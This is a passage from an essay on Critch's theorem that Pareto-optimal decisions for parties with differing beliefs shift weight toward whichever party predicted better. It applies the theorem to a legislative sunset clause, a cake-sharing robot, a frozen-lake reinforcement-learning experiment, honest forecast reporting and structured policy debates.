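1. Plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are the parties' expected utilities. The parties can also choose between plans by lottery, which fills in the space between the points and makes the whole shape convex. At any point on its outer edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives a set of weights. A plan is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some weights wᵢ that are not negative, it maximises the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

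2. Let pᵢ(o) be party i's probability for observation o, and let Vᵢ(a, o) be the utility that party i expects from action a after seeing o. If the plan takes action a(o) after observation o, the weighted sum is

 Σₒ Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(o)Vᵢ(a(o), o).

3. Each observation has its own term in this sum, so the best plan picks the best action for each observation separately. After seeing o, it maximises Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(o)Vᵢ(a, o). Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives

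 new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(o) ÷ Σₖ wₖpₖ(o).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. In Critch's proof, an imaginary coin decides which of the two parties is right about both how the world works and what is valuable. A Pareto-optimal machine acts as if it were learning how the coin landed. Critch acknowledges that people often consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way, but he derives the link between them from the requirement of Pareto optimality rather than assuming it. His full theorem covers any number of parties and a long series of observations and actions.

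In the licensing example, the factions start with equal weights. If enforcement turns out to be light, the industry faction's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the safety faction's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The law then scores

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6,

so the legislature keeps it, and the safety faction bears a loss of 3. If enforcement is strict, the legislature also keeps the law and the industry faction bears the loss. This is the price of honouring the factions' original agreement.

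With weights fixed at one half, the law would score −1 under either kind of enforcement and always lapse. So when the factions start with equal weights, the sunset clause never makes the outcome depend on enforcement, whichever method the legislature uses. Under the shifting rule, the clause makes the outcome depend on enforcement only if one faction starts with more than three quarters of the weight. The legislature then keeps the law only if that faction gets the enforcement it wants.

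Observations are usually less conclusive. Suppose the legislature sees only that inspectors made few visits in the first year, and both factions think this has an 80% chance under light enforcement and a 20% chance under strict. The industry faction's prior probability for the observation was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the safety faction's was 26%, so these become their weights. Each faction also updates its own probability of light enforcement, to 97% for the industry faction and 31% for the safety faction. The law is now worth about +0.89 to the industry faction and −0.23 to the safety faction, and the weighted sum is again +0.6.

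### The cake and the frozen lake

Critch shows with an example that fixed weights can't achieve this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will either split a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half the cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. But if Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

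A robot with fixed weights would split the cake if Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, and otherwise give it all to the person with more weight. At exactly one third or two thirds, it would be indifferent between these two actions, but it still could not give both people an expected 27. A robot with shifting weights starts at one half each. If it sees a red cake, it raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so giving her the whole cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

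However, the bet is wasteful because, whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while splitting the cake would give them 40 in total. Alice would prefer the bet only if she thought red was more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if he thought the same of green. No shared belief could meet both conditions, so the bet also fails the no-betting test.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated machine crossing a grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it slipped on a fifth of its moves. On a lake with no slipping, the machine set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success raised the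 first party's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1/0.8, so eight of them raised it about sixfold.

A designer who uses the rule should not let a faction report a probability of 0% or 100%, because the faction would permanently lose all its weight if something it had ruled out happened. On a slippery lake, for example, the first faction gave zero probability to the machine's first move failing. The move failed, and the faction lost all its weight at once.

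Less extreme forecasts can also concentrate power quickly if the legislature carries the weights over to other laws. If one faction assigns 90% probability to the correct outcome in three unrelated disputes and the other assigns it 10%, the second faction's weight falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Its values would then have almost no influence, even though nobody had shown anything wrong with them.

### Holding the losing faction to its bet

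Critch does not recommend his rule as a fair way to make decisions. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he called the theorem partly a negative result and said it could lead to bad outcomes. He is mainly interested in helping people cooperate. Each party has a fallback if negotiations fail, and a plan is more likely to seem worse than that fallback if it leaves out improvements everyone would welcome. But he warned that a plan designed only to secure cooperation might exploit people's different beliefs by having them bet against each other.

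The fallback in the licensing example is no bill, which is worth 0 to both factions. Of the Pareto-optimal plans in the table, only keeping the law either way is better than no bill for both factions. It is also the plan that guarantees one faction a loss of 3.

After that loss, the losing faction will want to leave the agreement. In the frozen-lake experiment, Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing party would expect from the rest of the journey. The party that wanted goal 2 stayed hopeful until the machine turned away, when its expectations fell sharply. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) note that contracts between people with different beliefs tend to contain hidden bets of this kind. They suggest that making the bets explicit could produce more attractive contracts, provided the parties will still honour the contracts after losing.

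An explicit bet could also do much less harm than the law. If the factions can compensate each other, they could leave the industry unlicensed and agree that the loser will pay the winner 1. Each would expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, more than the 0.6 from the law, and the loser would lose 1 instead of 3. They would have to bet on something they disagree about and will observe even without the law, such as whether the next budget funds new inspectors. If such a bet is available, keeping the law either way is no longer Pareto-optimal.

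Otherwise, the legislature needs a reason to hold the loser to the agreement instead of ignoring it and voting again once everyone knows how enforcement turned out. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues that groups should not always ignore the past in this way. He discusses the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Benjamin loses and asks for another toss, since his mother still prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. She replies, "You had your chance!" Agreeing to a second toss would have meant that he had a 75% chance of winning from the start.

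Hayashi does not think a past agreement is enough, because a group that only carried out old decisions would not be thinking for itself. He wants the group to keep using the same kind of formula but let the weights depend on what has happened. Critch's rule has this form, since the group always maximises a weighted sum.

Benjamin and his mother agreed on the odds, and he got the chance she had promised him. But the licensing factions never had a fair toss. Their forecasts could not both be right, so the losing faction can complain that the agreement rested on a mistake, although the mistake was its own.

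### When outsiders share the losses

The case for enforcing the bet is weaker when outsiders also have something to lose. Suppose customers have the same utilities as the safety faction but think light and strict enforcement are equally likely. They expect to lose 1 from a law that the legislature will keep either way. If neither faction represents the customers, the bet puts the customers' safety at risk as well as the factions' own interests.

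A designer can include the customers as a third party. If all three parties start with equal weights, light enforcement changes the weights of the industry faction, the safety faction and the customers to 0.6, 0.07 and 0.33. The law then scores −0.6, so the legislature lets it lapse. Strict enforcement changes the weights to 0.07, 0.6 and 0.33, the law scores about +0.73, and the legislature keeps it. The industry faction now expects to lose 0.3 from this plan, so it would rather have no bill. The unanimity that justified the bet therefore depended on leaving out the customers.

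Factions may bet on a forecast if only they would bear the losses, but they should not if other people would bear them too. If outsiders cannot take part, the legislature should use fixed weights and the jury's forecast for the consequences that outsiders bear.

### Whether factions would report honest forecasts

One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. The same reviewer thought parties may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer suggested that the rule discourages cheating, because a party keeps more influence if its stated beliefs predict events well.

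In the licensing example, it encourages cheating. Suppose the industry faction reports 50% instead of its true forecast of 90%, while the safety faction honestly reports 10%. If enforcement is light, the industry faction's weight rises to 0.83 and the legislature keeps the law. If enforcement is strict, its weight falls only to 0.36, still enough for the legislature to let the law lapse. To protect itself in case it is wrong, the industry faction has given up influence that it did not need. The table shows what each faction expects based on its true forecast, with the industry faction first.

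| | Safety faction reports 10% | Safety faction reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Industry faction reports 90% | +0.6, +0.6 | −0.3, +0.9 |
| Industry faction reports 50% | +0.9, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

Each faction does better by reporting 50%, whatever the other does. If both do so, their weights stay equal and the law always lapses. By their own forecasts, both then do worse than if they had reported honestly. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he leaves open. He also assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further. He suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for evidence that only the other party has.

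### Maps of possible policies

Environmental researchers have tried a less ambitious kind of conditional advice, which doesn't deal with the weights. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) want experts to act as mapmakers and leave policymakers to choose the route. The experts' reports would set out several combinations of goals and policies, the consequences of each, and the assumptions and value judgments behind them, without recommending one.

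Edenhofer and Kowarsch report that the part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that studies ways to limit warming already partly works this way. Its 2011 special report compared rival views of the future of bioenergy, and its 2014 report compared several levels of ambition for cutting emissions. Ariadne, a German research project, drew on the views of business, society and policymakers when it applied a related framework to the car industry. *Anticipatory climate policy mix pathways*, which presents a framework for road transport, argues that policies need to change as an energy transition proceeds, much as a sunset clause lets a law respond to events.

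A map can also change people's goals. In one of Edenhofer and Kowarsch's examples, a government wants to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible and relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise food prices, and clearing land for them could cause new emissions. The government then has to add food security to its goals and might even reconsider the 2°C target. A value panel should likewise be able to revise its ratings when a debate uncovers a consequence that the outcome descriptions left out, but it should not revise them merely because a forecast has changed.

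Edenhofer and Kowarsch also hope that maps will reveal policies that rival camps can support despite their different values. But the licensing factions' agreement shows that such shared support can depend on conflicting forecasts. The map should therefore show what each faction would get if the other's forecast were right, as the table at the start of this section does.

There is little evidence on how decision-makers use these reports. Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect that presenting several policy options will make it harder for politicians to claim that science leaves them no alternative. But they note that some policymakers do not want their preferred option challenged, and that some governments have strongly opposed studies of how their past policies performed. They still think the work is worthwhile because they assume that policymakers and the public are poorly informed about the options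 and that at least some people are willing to learn. Each party in a legislature could quote only the recommendation in the licensing report that suits it. Printing both recommendations in one table, beside the jury's own forecast, would make this harder.

### Debating each branch

A branch is a set of assumptions and the recommendation that follows from them. The arithmetic connecting the two is easy to check, so the debate should focus on the assumptions.

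1. Before the debate, each faction states its forecast and its reasons. The jury adds a branch for its own forecast and says how well the evidence supports each of the others. Otherwise, a forecast with no evidence behind it would look as respectable as one with a great deal.

2. Within a branch, one debater argues for the bill and the other against it, and both have to accept that branch's forecast. In the safety faction's branch, they may argue about how many firms would close under strict enforcement, but not about whether enforcement will be strict.

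3. Jurors judge the factual claims about consequences, and panel members rate the outcomes. The faction whose forecast the branch uses confirms that the debaters have described its beliefs correctly.

4. The same two debaters argue every branch, and each may quote what the other said elsewhere. The number of inspectors the regulator now employs does not depend on anyone's forecast, so a debater who gives different numbers in different branches has made a mistake or is lying.

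5. The debaters submit written cases for all the branches. The designer then picks one at random for a full debate and bases the reward on it. The debaters have to prepare every branch, but the judges hear only one long argument.

A law with a sunset clause also needs a jury after the vote, to decide what kind of enforcement the regulator has used. In the example with customers, the jury's finding determines whether the law survives, so each side has a strong reason to dispute borderline cases. The designer should write the jury's test into the plan before the vote, including what happens if inspectors visit a moderate number of firms. Critch's rule sets the weights using only the factions' forecasts, so the jury's original forecast doesn't affect them.

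### How many branches to include

With common weights, the report needs one branch for each faction's forecast. If it pairs every faction's forecast with every faction's values, it needs four branches for two factions and a hundred for ten. Separate disputes multiply branches just as they multiply states, so four yes-or-no questions allow 16 sets of answers. Two factions hold only two of those sets, and the report can usually leave out combinations that nobody believes.

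The number of possible plans grows much faster when plans can respond to events. Three yearly reviews, each finding light or strict enforcement, can produce eight histories. A plan needs a decision for each possible sequence of findings after each review, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 decisions. If each is a choice between having the law and not having it for the following year, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible plans. With Critch's rule, the legislature doesn't have to list them all. If each year's choice leaves later choices open and does not affect later results, the legislature only has to update the weights after each review and compare the two options. If repeal is permanent, it also has to consider how its choice affects later years.

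Someone still has to choose which branches the report includes. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other affected people to help select branches that cover the main positions in the political dispute. For the licensing bill, this means adding a branch for the customers. A report with only the two factions' forecasts and values could show unanimous support for a law that customers expect to harm them.
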